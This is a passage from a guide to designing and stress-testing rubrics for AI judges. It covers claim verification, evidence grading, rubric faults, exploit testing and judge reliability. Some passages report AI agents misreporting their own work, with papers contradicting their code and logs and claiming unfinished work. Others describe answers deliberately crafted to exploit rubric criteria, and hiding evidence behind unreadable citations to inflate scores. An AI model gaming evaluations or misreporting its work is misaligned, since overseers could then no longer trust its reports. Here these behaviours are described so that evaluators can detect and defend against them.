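| Headphone sales were 4% higher | Probably | Yes | Fairly strong, though the trial was short |
| Longer periods increase electronics sales | Unknown | Only for headphones | Weaker, because the trial covered one product |
| Customers have 30 days | Yes | No | Irrelevant, because the page is about delivery |
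| A rival's costs rose | Unknown | Cannot assess | Unknown |

The 30-day claim is true, but its citation doesn't support it, so judges could reasonably pass or fail it depending on how they interpret "well supported". The report's recommendation of 60 days could be wrong even if all four claims were true and correctly cited, because a 4% rise in sales may not cover the cost of the extra returns.

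Real systems can also do well on source quality and badly on the truth of their claims. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score the two separately in four models' answers to 3,135 prompts about news and politics. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average for source quality, 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 averaged 74.3 for source quality, and 91.1% of its answers were free of false claims. Claude's answers contained more claims (about 17 each, against 14 for GPT-5.5), but a larger share of those claims was also false (4.3%, against 0.85%).

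Human experts also agreed much more about the type of a source than about whether a claim was true. When Wilde and colleagues asked them to sort sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, compared with 0.39 when they judged claims. A combined score would hide this difference in reliability. But the type of a source is only a rough guide to its strength. A government press release is excellent evidence of what the government announced but may be poor evidence that the policy worked.

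A judge that compares a claim with its cited source can't tell whether the model relied on that source when it wrote the claim, because a citation added afterwards may still support the claim. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, cite research on systems that retrieve documents, in which up to 57% of citations seemed to be justifications added afterwards.

### How medicine grades evidence

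Medical researchers rate the strength of evidence with a well-established system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations). Raters assess a body of studies for one outcome at a time, such as how much a treatment improves walking after a stroke. *The Effectiveness of Therapeutic Exercise Interventions With Virtual Reality* describes the four levels, which range from "high" to "very low". "High" means that the raters are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means that the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

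Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Raters lower it by one or two levels for each serious problem they find: a risk of bias in the studies, conflicting results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates, or signs that some results went unpublished. A large effect, or one that grows with the dose, can raise the rating. In the shop's case, a rater would call the trial indirect evidence for electronics in general because it covered only headphones.

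Published agreement between raters is fairly high but varies from pair to pair. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* compared one reviewer's GRADE ratings with those of three colleagues and reported kappas of 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. The two raters in *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain* agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Their counting rules tied each level to the number of serious problems, which may have helped.

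These teams were reporting on their own ratings, so raters outside the teams might agree less. *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) observed that researchers had written much about GRADE but had seldom tested it systematically. For *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, two reviewers re-rated all the evidence under one set of predefined criteria, because earlier reviews might have differed in how strictly they applied GRADE.

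AI evaluators can borrow two features of GRADE. First, raters who lower a certainty rating must give a reason from a short list, so a second rater can see where they disagree. Second, raters judge the certainty of the evidence separately from what to do about it. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that guideline panels use a different process to turn certainty ratings into recommendations.

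GRADE doesn't apply directly to most AI outputs because it presupposes a search for all the relevant studies, and an AI answer may cite only one page for each claim. A judge can use GRADE's reasons for rating evidence down to describe that page's weaknesses, but it should not call the result a GRADE rating.

### Splitting the text into claims

To check claims one at a time, judges need the same list of claims. Wilde and colleagues first have a model extract everything in an answer that someone might be able to verify. They then keep only claims that pass four filters:

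- The claim makes sense on its own.
- It is specific enough to check.
- It makes a single assertion.
- It preserves the meaning of the original, with nothing added or left out.

The last filter matters because splitting can change a claim. If a judge shortens "in a trial, headphone sales were 4% higher" to "headphone sales were 4% higher", the judge has removed a qualification and may then mark the agent down for omitting it.

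Judges who apply the same filters can still count claims differently. One judge might treat the sentence about the trial as one claim. Another might split it into three: that a trial took place, that it compared 60 days with 30, and that sales were 4% higher. The source fully supports all three, so splitting the sentence raises the share of fully supported claims from one in four (25%) to three in six (50%), even though the judges agree about every fact. The simplest remedy is to produce the list of claims once, have a person check it, and give every judge the same copy.

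The list should include only material claims. Ozturk and Aydiner define a material claim as a statement whose truth, scope or qualification could reasonably affect how a reader interprets the text or acts. They leave out transitions, restatements of the question and hedges with no factual content. All four claims about the return period are material, but "return policies are an important topic for retailers" is not. Without this rule, a model could raise its score by padding an answer with safe, trivial facts.

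Splitting an output into claims and checking each one can make a judge more accurate. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) compared two prompts for GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, on about 476 human-labelled outputs from a recruitment company's system. One prompt asked for an overall answer. The other told the judge to list the claims, check each against the source document and then combine the results, all within one request. The second prompt raised the judge's accuracy from 80.5% to 88.1% on whether the output attributed information correctly, and from 96.2% to 98.7% on whether it made any attribution at all.

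On two other criteria, stricter checks lowered the judge's measured accuracy, from 95.6% to 82.1% for details of jobs and from 100% to 91.4% for logical plausibility. Qi and colleagues attribute the drops to outdated human labels, and a later review confirmed that 67 labels were outdated. But the two drops together cover roughly 105 verdicts, so outdated labels can explain at most about two thirds of them. In the other cases, the judge may have been too strict. A team that tightens its judge's checks should have people re-examine the disputed labels before deciding whether the judge has improved.

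### Finding and reading the evidence

The next step is to match each claim with the evidence given for it in the output. The rubric must specify whether the judge may also look for other evidence. A judge checking citations should use only the cited source. If it searches the shop's website and finds the returns policy, it has shown that the 30-day claim is true, but the citation to the delivery page is still wrong.

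Wilde and colleagues let their judge search the internet because it assesses whether answers are true. They also give it the date of each answer so that it can check claims against what was known at the time. Without the date, a judge might reject a correct answer about an office-holder who has since resigned.

A search can return evidence that is on topic but doesn't settle the claim. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested this by having models label 1,752 biomedical and health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. Small models built for classification had an average macro F1 of 0.547 when they saw only the claim. Their score fell to 0.386 when they were also given abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research, and rose to 0.692 when they were given the dataset's reference evidence instead. Language models that returned only a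 label gained almost nothing from the abstracts (0.331 to 0.343) but nearly doubled their score with the reference evidence (0.648). A reviewer agent that gathers its own evidence therefore needs to check that each passage addresses the claim before deciding whether the passage supports it.

The evidence for an AI agent's claims about its own work may be outside the text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to carry out research directions proposed by scientists and write papers on the results. The judge received each paper with its code and execution logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the check for honesty. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 it reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 it claimed work that the agent had not completed. A judge that saw only the papers could not have made most of these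 comparisons.

Once it has the source, the judge should point to the passage that bears on the claim. In Wang and colleagues' system, the judge gives only the number of a passage, and a program copies the original text. This prevents the judge from inventing a quotation. It also lets a second judge, or a person, see what the verdict is based on.

Software can remove the relevant passage before a model reads it. Ozturk and Aydiner found that their system had cut the text containing the answer in 118 of 221 cases when it trimmed documents to fit a model's input limit. After they fixed the system, the text was present in all 221. A judge with the same fault would mark good citations as unsupported.

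Simple automatic checks are a poor substitute for reading the passage. Ozturk and Aydiner tested whether word overlap could separate 64 claims that the evidence contradicted from 12 that it did not address. Word overlap scored 0.008 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The contradicted claims almost always had the higher overlap, presumably because a passage that contradicts a claim uses many of the same words.

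Small models trained to detect whether one text follows from another are more sophisticated, but their results can differ widely. Deka and Singh used four of them to check whether the evidence their systems wrote followed from the reference evidence. One model classified 67% of the passages as following from the reference, and another classified only 8% that way.

### Scope, qualifications and contradictions

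In many difficult cases, the source supports something close to the claim. Deka and Singh had their raters look for a correlation presented as a cause, a change in certainty, a finding transferred to a different population, an invented detail, or an omitted uncertainty. The claim about electronics transfers a finding from one product to a whole category and presents a result from a single three-month trial as a general rule.

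Experts disagree about how strictly to judge claims. In a study by Wilde and colleagues, specialists with fact-checking experience labelled about 300 claims as true or false. They were instructed to use "false" only for clear contradictions backed by evidence and to mark ambiguous claims as true. Even so, agreement between them, measured by alpha, was only 0.39. Their written reasons showed that they mostly agreed on the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could find the same statements by the same governments and still disagree about whether they justify "most".

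The AI judge had a macro F1 of 0.69 against the final expert labels. It was better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones, and it rejected many claims that the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 of these rejections. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim had an ambiguity or flaw. For instance, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, but some remained. Counting the rejections that matched the expert labels from the start, Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the judge's rejections were correct or defensible.

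That estimate is limited because the review covered only claims that the judge had rejected, not false claims that it had accepted. A defensible rejection may also still break the rule, since the instructions were to mark ambiguous claims as true. Part of the problem is that neither "true" nor "false" fits a claim that is right in substance but too broad. A middle verdict would cover claims that the evidence supports in part but not in their full scope.

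The judge should record contradiction separately from lack of support. The delivery page neither supports nor contradicts the 30-day claim. A page giving customers 14 days would be a more serious problem, because either the claim or the page must be wrong. The judge should look for contradictions in the cited source, in any other evidence it has, and elsewhere in the same output. It should quote both statements so that another judge can check whether they conflict.

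People find it hard to agree on contradictions within an output. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to compare pairs of research reports on eight aspects of logic. Agreement was lowest on internal consistency, with a kappa of 0.42 even when the annotators had instructions written for each pair, compared with at least 0.68 on the other seven aspects.

### Recording how much support there is

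The judge can now give each claim a verdict. The scale below closely follows the one that Ozturk and Aydiner propose, with a contradiction noted separately:

| Verdict | When to use it | Claim in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | The source establishes the whole claim, including its scope and qualifications | Headphone sales |
| Partial support | The source establishes part of the claim but not an important detail, its scope or a qualification | Electronics sales |
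| No support | The judge can read the source, but the source does not adequately support the claim | The 30-day period |
| Unassessable | The output cites a source, but the judge can't read enough of it to decide | The rival's costs |
| No source | The output offers no evidence for the claim | None |

Ozturk and Aydiner propose this scale and specify how two people should split texts into claims and score them independently, but they report no completed evaluation of either task. Their work therefore doesn't yet show how often judges would choose the same verdict.

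Deka and Singh tested a similar scale, with the labels supported, partially supported, unsupported, contradicted and unclear. Two master's students in biotechnology and two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, used the same rubric to rate 100 outputs in which AI systems had assessed a biomedical claim and written a passage of evidence. The two students agreed on the evidence label for 56% of the outputs (a kappa of 0.391), and the two AI judges agreed on 36%. All four raters agreed on 22%, and at least three agreed on 45%.

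These figures probably understate how well people and judges could do. The researchers deliberately included many difficult outputs, and the students were not experienced fact-checkers. The raters also gave one label to a whole passage, which could contain several statements of varying quality. The agreement figures count a disagreement between "supported" and "partially supported" the same as one between "supported" and "contradicted". Still, the study is good evidence that a list of labels is not enough to make judges agree. The earlier steps, which specify the claim and the passage to compare, may matter more than the labels, although no study here has compared the two directly.

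### Uncheckable claims and the denominator

If the evaluator leaves claims that the judge couldn't assess out of the total, it can reward an output for hiding its evidence, as with criteria the judge can't assess. The agent's paragraph has four claims, of which one is fully supported and one is unassessable. The share of claims with full support is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, but it rises to 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, if the evaluator drops the unassessable claim.

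The difference looks small, but the agent can widen it. Suppose the agent replaces its citations for the electronics claim and the 30-day claim with two more confidential memos. The paragraph is now harder to check, and no claim has better evidence than before:

| Version of the paragraph | Claims the judge can assess | Fully supported, out of all claims | Fully supported, out of assessable claims |
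|---|---|---|---|
| Original citations | 3 of 4 | 25% | 33% |
| Two more confidential memos | 1 of 4 | 25% | 100% |

Ozturk and Aydiner therefore keep every material claim in the denominator of their main measure:

claim support rate = fully supported claims ÷ all material claims

They also report the share of claims that the judge could assess (here 75% for the original and 25% for the altered version) and the support rate among those claims. The support rate helps show how good the readable evidence is, but it should never appear without the assessable share.

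An evaluation can also drop claims from the denominator before the judge gives any verdicts. Wilde and colleagues filter out claims that are too vague to verify, so a model that writes vaguely gives the judge fewer chances to find an error. Their source-quality score excludes answers that cite no sources, so a model can avoid a low score on a difficult question by citing nothing. Both choices are sensible for measuring what remains, but the evaluator should publish the number of claims and answers removed for each model.

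The unit of the score can also change which model ranks higher. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better than Grok 4.3 on the share of answers with at least one false claim (41.1% against 42.9%), but Grok had a lower average share of false claims (3.62% against 4.30%). The first measure may matter more to someone who publishes the answers unedited, and the second to an editor who will check every claim.

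### Whether the conclusion follows

The judge also has to examine the argument, because verdicts on separate claims don't settle whether the shop should allow 60 days. Zhao and colleagues base their criteria for arguments on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. They ask whether the report gives enough relevant evidence for its main claims, whether it includes the reasoning that links the evidence to the conclusion (the "warrant"), and whether it limits the conclusion where necessary. The agent's report has no warrant. It would need to show that the profit on extra sales exceeds the cost of extra returns, but its only claim about costs is evidence against allowing 60 days.

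Written criteria made people much more consistent in judging which of two reports was more logical. Three trained annotators had a kappa of 0.37 with no rubric, 0.67 with general definitions of the eight aspects of logic, and 0.71 with questions that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had based on those definitions and tailored to the two reports. With these tailored questions, kappa was 0.78 for the sufficiency of evidence, 0.73 for warrants and 0.74 for limits on the conclusion.

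Most of the gain came from the general definitions, which also take less work to produce. The small extra gain from the tailored questions is hard to interpret, because they came with examples of good and bad passages and hints about where annotators should look. Shared hints may make people agree more without making them more accurate. Choosing the better of two reports may also be easier than deciding whether a single report's argument is good enough.

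AI judges can also favour reports with flawed logic. Zhao and colleagues damaged one aspect of the logic in reports from 300 sampled cases and checked whether judges still preferred the damaged version. OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, was unusually likely to do so when the damage affected a warrant or the connection between neighbouring statements. The researchers suspect that it filled the gap with its own reasoning. A rubric can guard against this by requiring the judge to quote the sentence that states the warrant, and to mark the warrant as missing if there is none.

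A quotation isn't always enough to judge whether an argument works. Lee and colleagues found this when they compared their judge, GPT-6 Astra, with scientists. Scientists who had written the original papers each read three AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a follow-up had achieved its goal. The rubrics covered 94% of the 133 weaknesses that the scientists would have raised as reviewers, and the judge agreed with 83% of those. For 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact, coverage was 75% and agreement was 64%. These figures include only criticisms the scientists made, so they don't measure how often the judge found fault where the scientists saw none.

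One disagreement concerned a paper on modelling the forces between atoms. Two criteria covered whether published work motivated the new method and how seriously the paper engaged with that work. The judge gave high marks on both with high confidence, and pointed to passages that compared the method with several earlier ones. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but objected that they only summarised earlier work and did not show "how it motivated the present work".

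The judge had found real passages on the right topic but had not checked whether they explained the method's design. A narrower criterion might have caught this, such as one that required the judge to name one feature of the method and quote the sentence explaining which earlier finding led to it. Someone would still have to decide whether the explanation is convincing, and Lee and colleagues leave that to experts.

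## Testing the rubric before judges rely on it

Even the best judge can't make up for a rubric that omits or misstates what matters. If the shop's rubric has no criterion for the return period, an answer that gives the wrong period won't be marked down for it. A team can find many such mistakes by reading the criteria closely and trying them on answers with known faults.

### Common faults

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) sort rubric faults into nine types, based on experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. The shop's rubric could have any of these seven:

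| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Two behaviours in one criterion | "Gives the return period and mentions the receipt", for a single point |
| Missing criterion | The customer asks about returns and exchanges, but no criterion covers exchanges |
| Redundancy | "States the 30-day limit" and "tells the customer how long they have" both earn points |
| Rigidity | "Uses the words 'within 30 calendar days'", which fails an answer that says "up to 30 days" |
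| Impossible to check from the record | "Matches the shop's policy", when the judge has no copy of the policy |
| Bad weights | Five points for a friendly greeting and one for the right return period |
| Easy to satisfy without the intended quality | "Cites at least three policy sections", even if none is relevant |

The other two types are vague wording, such as "clear" with no explanation, and criteria that grade something the task didn't ask for.

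Experts make these mistakes too. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, describes a rubric for a conversation about leg cramps. One criterion gave 9 points for advising the user to see a doctor if severe cramps persisted, and another took away 9 points for omitting that advice, so the advice made a difference of 18 points. Reviewers deleted the penalty. They also found criteria that contradicted each other because the benchmark had merged lists from several physicians.

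AI judges can help find faults in a rubric, but they disagree about which criteria are faulty. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five judges check the physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional. Individual judges flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of the criteria for bundling several requirements. The average kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of fault. The same models agreed well (0.74 to 0.88) when they applied the criteria to answers. Judges can evidently apply a criterion consistently without agreeing on whether it is a good one, so a person should check the criteria they flag.

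Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether bundling changes scores. They split each bundled criterion into equal parts and had the same judge grade the same answers again. If a 6-point criterion requires "at least one of" three things, an answer with one of them earns 6 points before the split and 2 after. If the criterion requires "all of" them, an answer with two earns 0 points before the split and 4 after.

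Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that had them, depending on the model and judge. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by about 19 points in the conversations that had those. Across the whole benchmark, six models lost between 0.6 and 2.9 points each, and their ranking stayed the same. Bundling therefore matters more to a team with a fixed pass mark than to one that only compares models. Bundling is sometimes appropriate. If any one of three drugs would be suitable, the physician should write "at least one of".

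### Planting faults in rubrics

Aich and colleagues tested whether statistics could identify a rubric's faults. They started with 60 rubrics written by experts, half for professional tasks and half for technical work on the command line. For each of eight faults, they made a damaged version of every rubric by introducing that fault into half its criteria, which produced 480 versions. They made another 240 from 15 of the rubrics by altering a quarter or three quarters of the criteria, for a total of 720.

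They then calculated 17 signals for each version. One was the average content validity ratio, a measure from 1975 based on a panel's votes about whether each criterion is essential to the task:

content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" - half the panel) ÷ half the panel

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the criterion essential and -1 if nobody does. Four votes from a panel of five give (4 - 2.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. In this study, GPT-5.5 played the panel's five different experts. Other signals included the number of criteria, how much they overlapped and how well they covered the task's objectives.

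Each of the eight planted faults changed at least one signal. The content validity ratio fell sharply when criteria became rigid, irrelevant to the task or easy to satisfy without the intended quality, and it fell further as the share of damaged criteria grew. Only redundancy changed the overlap measure. A simple classifier using all 17 signals correctly identified the fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It mostly confused vague wording with uncheckable criteria, and rigid criteria with irrelevant ones.

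Claude Opus 4.8 read each rubric with its task and named the fault correctly 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and identified none of the 60 rubrics with uncheckable criteria.

This comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on other damaged rubrics and was given the change in each signal from the undamaged version. Claude was given a single rubric with nothing to compare it with. A team testing a new rubric has no undamaged version either. This makes missing criteria especially hard to detect, because removing criteria changed their number but hardly affected the content validity ratio, and a team that counts 12 criteria can't tell from that number that there should be 16. Bundling criteria even improved one signal, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task and so raises the average relevance.

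The signals largely missed bad weights. In a separate test with 105 altered rubrics, Aich and colleagues left the wording alone and moved points from essential criteria to inessential ones. Of the 17 signals, only a measure of coverage responded, and it is the only one whose formula uses the weights.

They therefore added a check that compares each criterion's weight with the panel's votes. In the original expert rubrics, the average rank correlation between the two was only 0.195. It was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could calculate it, which means that larger weights tended to go to criteria the panel considered less essential. Aich and colleagues call these rubrics weighted backwards, which may be too strong because the panel was a language model and the human experts may have had good reasons for their weights. When a rubric has few criteria, the correlation can also be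 negative by chance. A negative result is still a good reason to ask the rubric's author about the weights.

A more direct check is to calculate the score of an answer that fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. In the expert rubrics, the answer still scored 95% on average when it failed the essential criterion with the smallest weight. Such high scores are hard to avoid in long rubrics, since each of 20 equally weighted criteria is worth only 5%.

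### Planting errors in answers

Another way to find missing criteria is to insert an error into an answer and see whether its score falls. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with three medical benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions, and a second model inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, without regard to the criteria. The same judge then scored both versions against the benchmark's rubric.

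Doctors and other clinically trained reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet both versions often received the same score under the rubrics. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score.

The rubrics caught errors best when a criterion checked the fact that was wrong. In a related test, Farrow and colleagues applied rubrics that a model had written from the relevant medical facts to 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the share of ties among the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

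Adding criteria for known errors helped, but the rubric's author has to anticipate each error. Checking answers against retrieved sources caught some of the other errors. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers. Some of those flags may be false alarms and others real mistakes by o3, so a team should have a person confirm that the "correct" version is correct before using it as a test.

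### PReMISE's four tests

PReMISE, the framework that the 60-day returns example comes from, tests rubrics that apply to many different prompts. Roy and colleagues first check the structure of each criterion by having three AI judges decide whether it covers a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, can be checked from the record, is concrete enough to apply and has a clear scope. A criterion gets one point for each of these five properties.

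The reliability test measures how much three judges agree, how often one judge changes its choice when rerun, and whether scores stay the same when someone rewords a criterion. The human-preference test measures how often a judge using the rubric agrees with people about which of two answers is better.

The last test measures how well a criterion resists exploitation. One model writes answers meant to score well on the criterion while lacking the quality it should reward, and a second model scores them. A third model, without access to the scores, judges whether each high-scoring answer is an exploit. The result is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and are judged to be exploits.

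Roy and colleagues applied these tests to rubrics from six sources, using four collections of human choices between answers. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and PReMISE itself derive criteria from such choices. AgentEval derives them from a description of the task. The table gives PReMISE's results before any repairs:

| Source of the rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Matches with human choices | Successful exploits |
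|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

No source did best on every test. CritiQ had the best structure and AgentEval the highest agreement. Auto-Rubric was the hardest to exploit and matched human choices most often, but it had the lowest agreement. Its criteria were narrow, and in one collection only about 3% of them applied to a typical prompt. Judges using Inverse CAI's rubrics agreed much more, but more than half of the attempts to exploit those rubrics succeeded. A team that measured only agreement would have chosen Inverse CAI over Auto-Rubric.

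Roy and colleagues then repaired their own rubric in two ways. To match human preferences better, they kept only criteria on which the answer people preferred usually scored higher. This would remove a criterion about length, for instance, if it gave different scores to the answers in many pairs but favoured the preferred one only half the time. Matches with human choices rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, about level with the best of the other sources. Agreement among judges fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.499, and the remaining criteria applied to fewer prompts.

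In the other repair, the researchers rewrote criteria that had led to high scores for bad answers, for example by limiting when the criteria applied or stating what should not earn credit. They accepted a new version only if it reduced exploitation without lowering agreement in a development test. The rate of successful exploits fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement in the final test was almost unchanged at 0.519. When they allowed agreement to fall further, to 0.488, the exploit rate dropped to 29.9%.

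These improvements came from two different rubrics. The rubric that was harder to exploit matched human choices only 64.9% of the time. A single rubric with both repairs had an average exploit rate of about 38% and average agreement of about 0.47 across the four collections.

The exploit rates are also approximate. People who checked the third model's exploit labels agreed with 72.7% of them. Different attacking and checking models could give different rates, so the figures are more useful for comparing versions of a rubric than for estimating the risk in real use.

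Some criteria should not be tested by how well they match human preferences. Many customers would prefer the answer that promises 60 days, so repairing the rubric based on their choices might remove the criterion that catches that error. Roy and colleagues therefore exclude rubrics for safety limits and firm policies, which should override preferences.

### Predicting verdicts without the answer

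A program can often predict a judge's verdict on an answer without seeing the answer, even though the verdict should depend on it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, apply HealthBench's criteria to answers from four other models. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion's text alone.

The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88 on criteria held back from training. This measure weights "met" and "not met" equally, so always predicting the more common verdict scores 0.5. The classifier also did better than chance on criteria from *ResearchRubrics*.

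This doesn't prove that the judge is biased, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most medical answers will meet "advises seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse", and few will meet "gives the maximum daily dose for a child under six". A classifier can learn this pattern even from a perfect judge's verdicts. Some HealthBench criteria also recur in many conversations, so identical wording may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

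Bagaria and colleagues recognised the problem of difficulty and ran two further tests. In one, a model wrote two answers for each criterion, one intended to meet it and one intended to violate it. The judge assessed both answers correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both the same verdict in 44.4% and reversed the verdicts in 17.8%. These results are poor, but the judge and the model that wrote the answers were both small and old, and some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, despite a manual check.

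In the other test, they reversed the criterion and left the answer unchanged. The judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama. These figures are weak evidence against the judge because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions a doctor fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". The judge decided that the answer met neither version in 82.4% of the Gemma cases.

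A team can test whether a judge's verdict depends on the quality it is meant to assess by making small changes to an answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes two checks: the verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect that quality, and it should change after a small edit that does. Judges that scored at least 0.90 for stability averaged 0.945 on that measure but only 0.319 for sensitivity to relevant changes. Testing only with reworded answers would have missed this weakness.

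### Removing criteria that divide judges

Some teams test criteria by having several judges apply them and discarding those on which the judges disagree. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, keeps a criterion only if three judges agree on all ten reports and the criterion separates at least one report from the others.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, argue that this removes too many good criteria. If each judge makes independent mistakes on just 4.5% of verdicts, about three quarters of the criteria will fail the test by chance. They replace the rule with a score for each criterion:

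score = (1 + outputs on which all judges agree) ÷ (2 + outputs judged)

At the strictest setting tested, a criterion must score at least 0.80. If the judges agree on nine of ten outputs, the criterion scores 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 and is kept, but if they agree on only eight, it scores 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 and is dropped. A further step selects the remaining criteria that best distinguish between systems. The method needs at least three judges.

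On a set of legal tasks with human verdicts, removing disputed criteria raised the kappa between judges and people from 0.604 to 0.743. Agreement rose because the researchers stopped counting the criteria that the judges found difficult. They reused the same verdicts, so the judges didn't become more accurate. The judges marked criteria as met 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and removing disputed criteria did not fully correct this leniency.

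The main objection to removing disputed criteria is that they may be the ones that matter most. Three judges will easily agree on whether an answer greets the customer, but they may differ on whether it explains an exception to the returns policy clearly enough. If the shop removes the second criterion, its scores become more consistent but are a weaker measure of whether customers get the help they need. For one group of financial tasks, Chen, Sun and colleagues kept only 286 of 624 criteria. They acknowledge that consistent judging is necessary but doesn't show that experts would endorse a criterion.

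Evidence is mixed on whether judges disagree more about important criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges' verdicts on 931 criteria for reports from three AI research systems. Across all three systems, the judges agreed about as well on core criteria (a kappa of 0.532) as on the whole set, and least on optional extras (0.477). But for the best system, agreement on core criteria was only 0.314. Removing disputed criteria could therefore do the most harm when a team is comparing strong systems.

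Disagreement can also come from the judge rather than the criterion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a criterion that required answers to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. One answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet GPT-4o mini gave it a much higher rating than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did. The criterion was clear, and removing it would have hidden one judge's leniency. In that study's training runs, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of the cases that the researchers set aside because the judges disagreed.

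A team should find out why judges disagree about a criterion before deleting it. If the team still deletes the criterion, it should report what the scores no longer cover.

### An acceptance test for a new rubric

A team can run a basic test with a second expert, three judges and a small set of outputs:

1. Ask the second expert to list what a good answer needs before reading the rubric, then compare the list with the criteria. This can reveal missing criteria that a review of the existing ones would overlook.
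2. Have the expert accept or reject each criterion and check it for the faults in the table above. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial tasks, independent reviewers and authors agreed on 93.9% of criteria.
3. For each essential criterion, calculate the score of an answer that fails it and meets all the others. If that answer would still pass, change the weights or make the criterion mandatory.
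4. Take an answer that the expert has confirmed is correct and make several copies, each with one serious error. Every error should lower the score. Also make a copy with different wording but the same content, whose score should stay the same.
5. Score a good answer that takes an unusual approach and a polished one that lacks the intended quality. A low score for the good answer suggests rigidity, and a high score for the polished one suggests that the rubric is easy to exploit.
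6. Run the judges on outputs from several systems and inspect criteria that every output passes, every output fails or the judges dispute. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Portuguese-language chats, also flags criteria that the two best systems fail and the worst one passes, which can mean that a criterion rewards the wrong thing.

A criterion that every output passes may be worth keeping if it checks for a rare but serious mistake, such as a dangerous dose. The team should set its pass marks before it sees the results and repeat the fourth and fifth steps whenever someone edits a criterion.

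## Keeping the judging conditions the same

A rubric that passes its tests can still produce different scores when two teams run it differently. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether AI judges notice omissions in clinical notes. Given the same 151 pairs and exactly the same prompt, one judge scored 0.546 with reasoning turned off and 0.669 with reasoning set to high. With a more carefully engineered prompt, more reasoning raised the score by only 0.013, which could be chance.

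The effect also depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), more reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference on which proofs should pass from 0.72 to 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement stayed at 0.840 because the changes in ten of its 200 decisions cancelled out, so the average alone would not show them.

### What to fix and record

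| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Rubric | The exact text, weights and examples, with a version number that changes at every edit |
| Model | The provider and exact version, since a name like "latest" can point to a different model next month |
| Reasoning | The reasoning setting and the limit on output length |
| Evidence | Every document the judge receives, with its date, and whether the judge may search for more |
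| Order | The order of the answers, the criteria and the score levels |
| Output format | The form of the reply, and whether the judge explains itself before the verdict |
| Failed outputs | What counts as a failure, how often the software retries, and how the total treats the rest |
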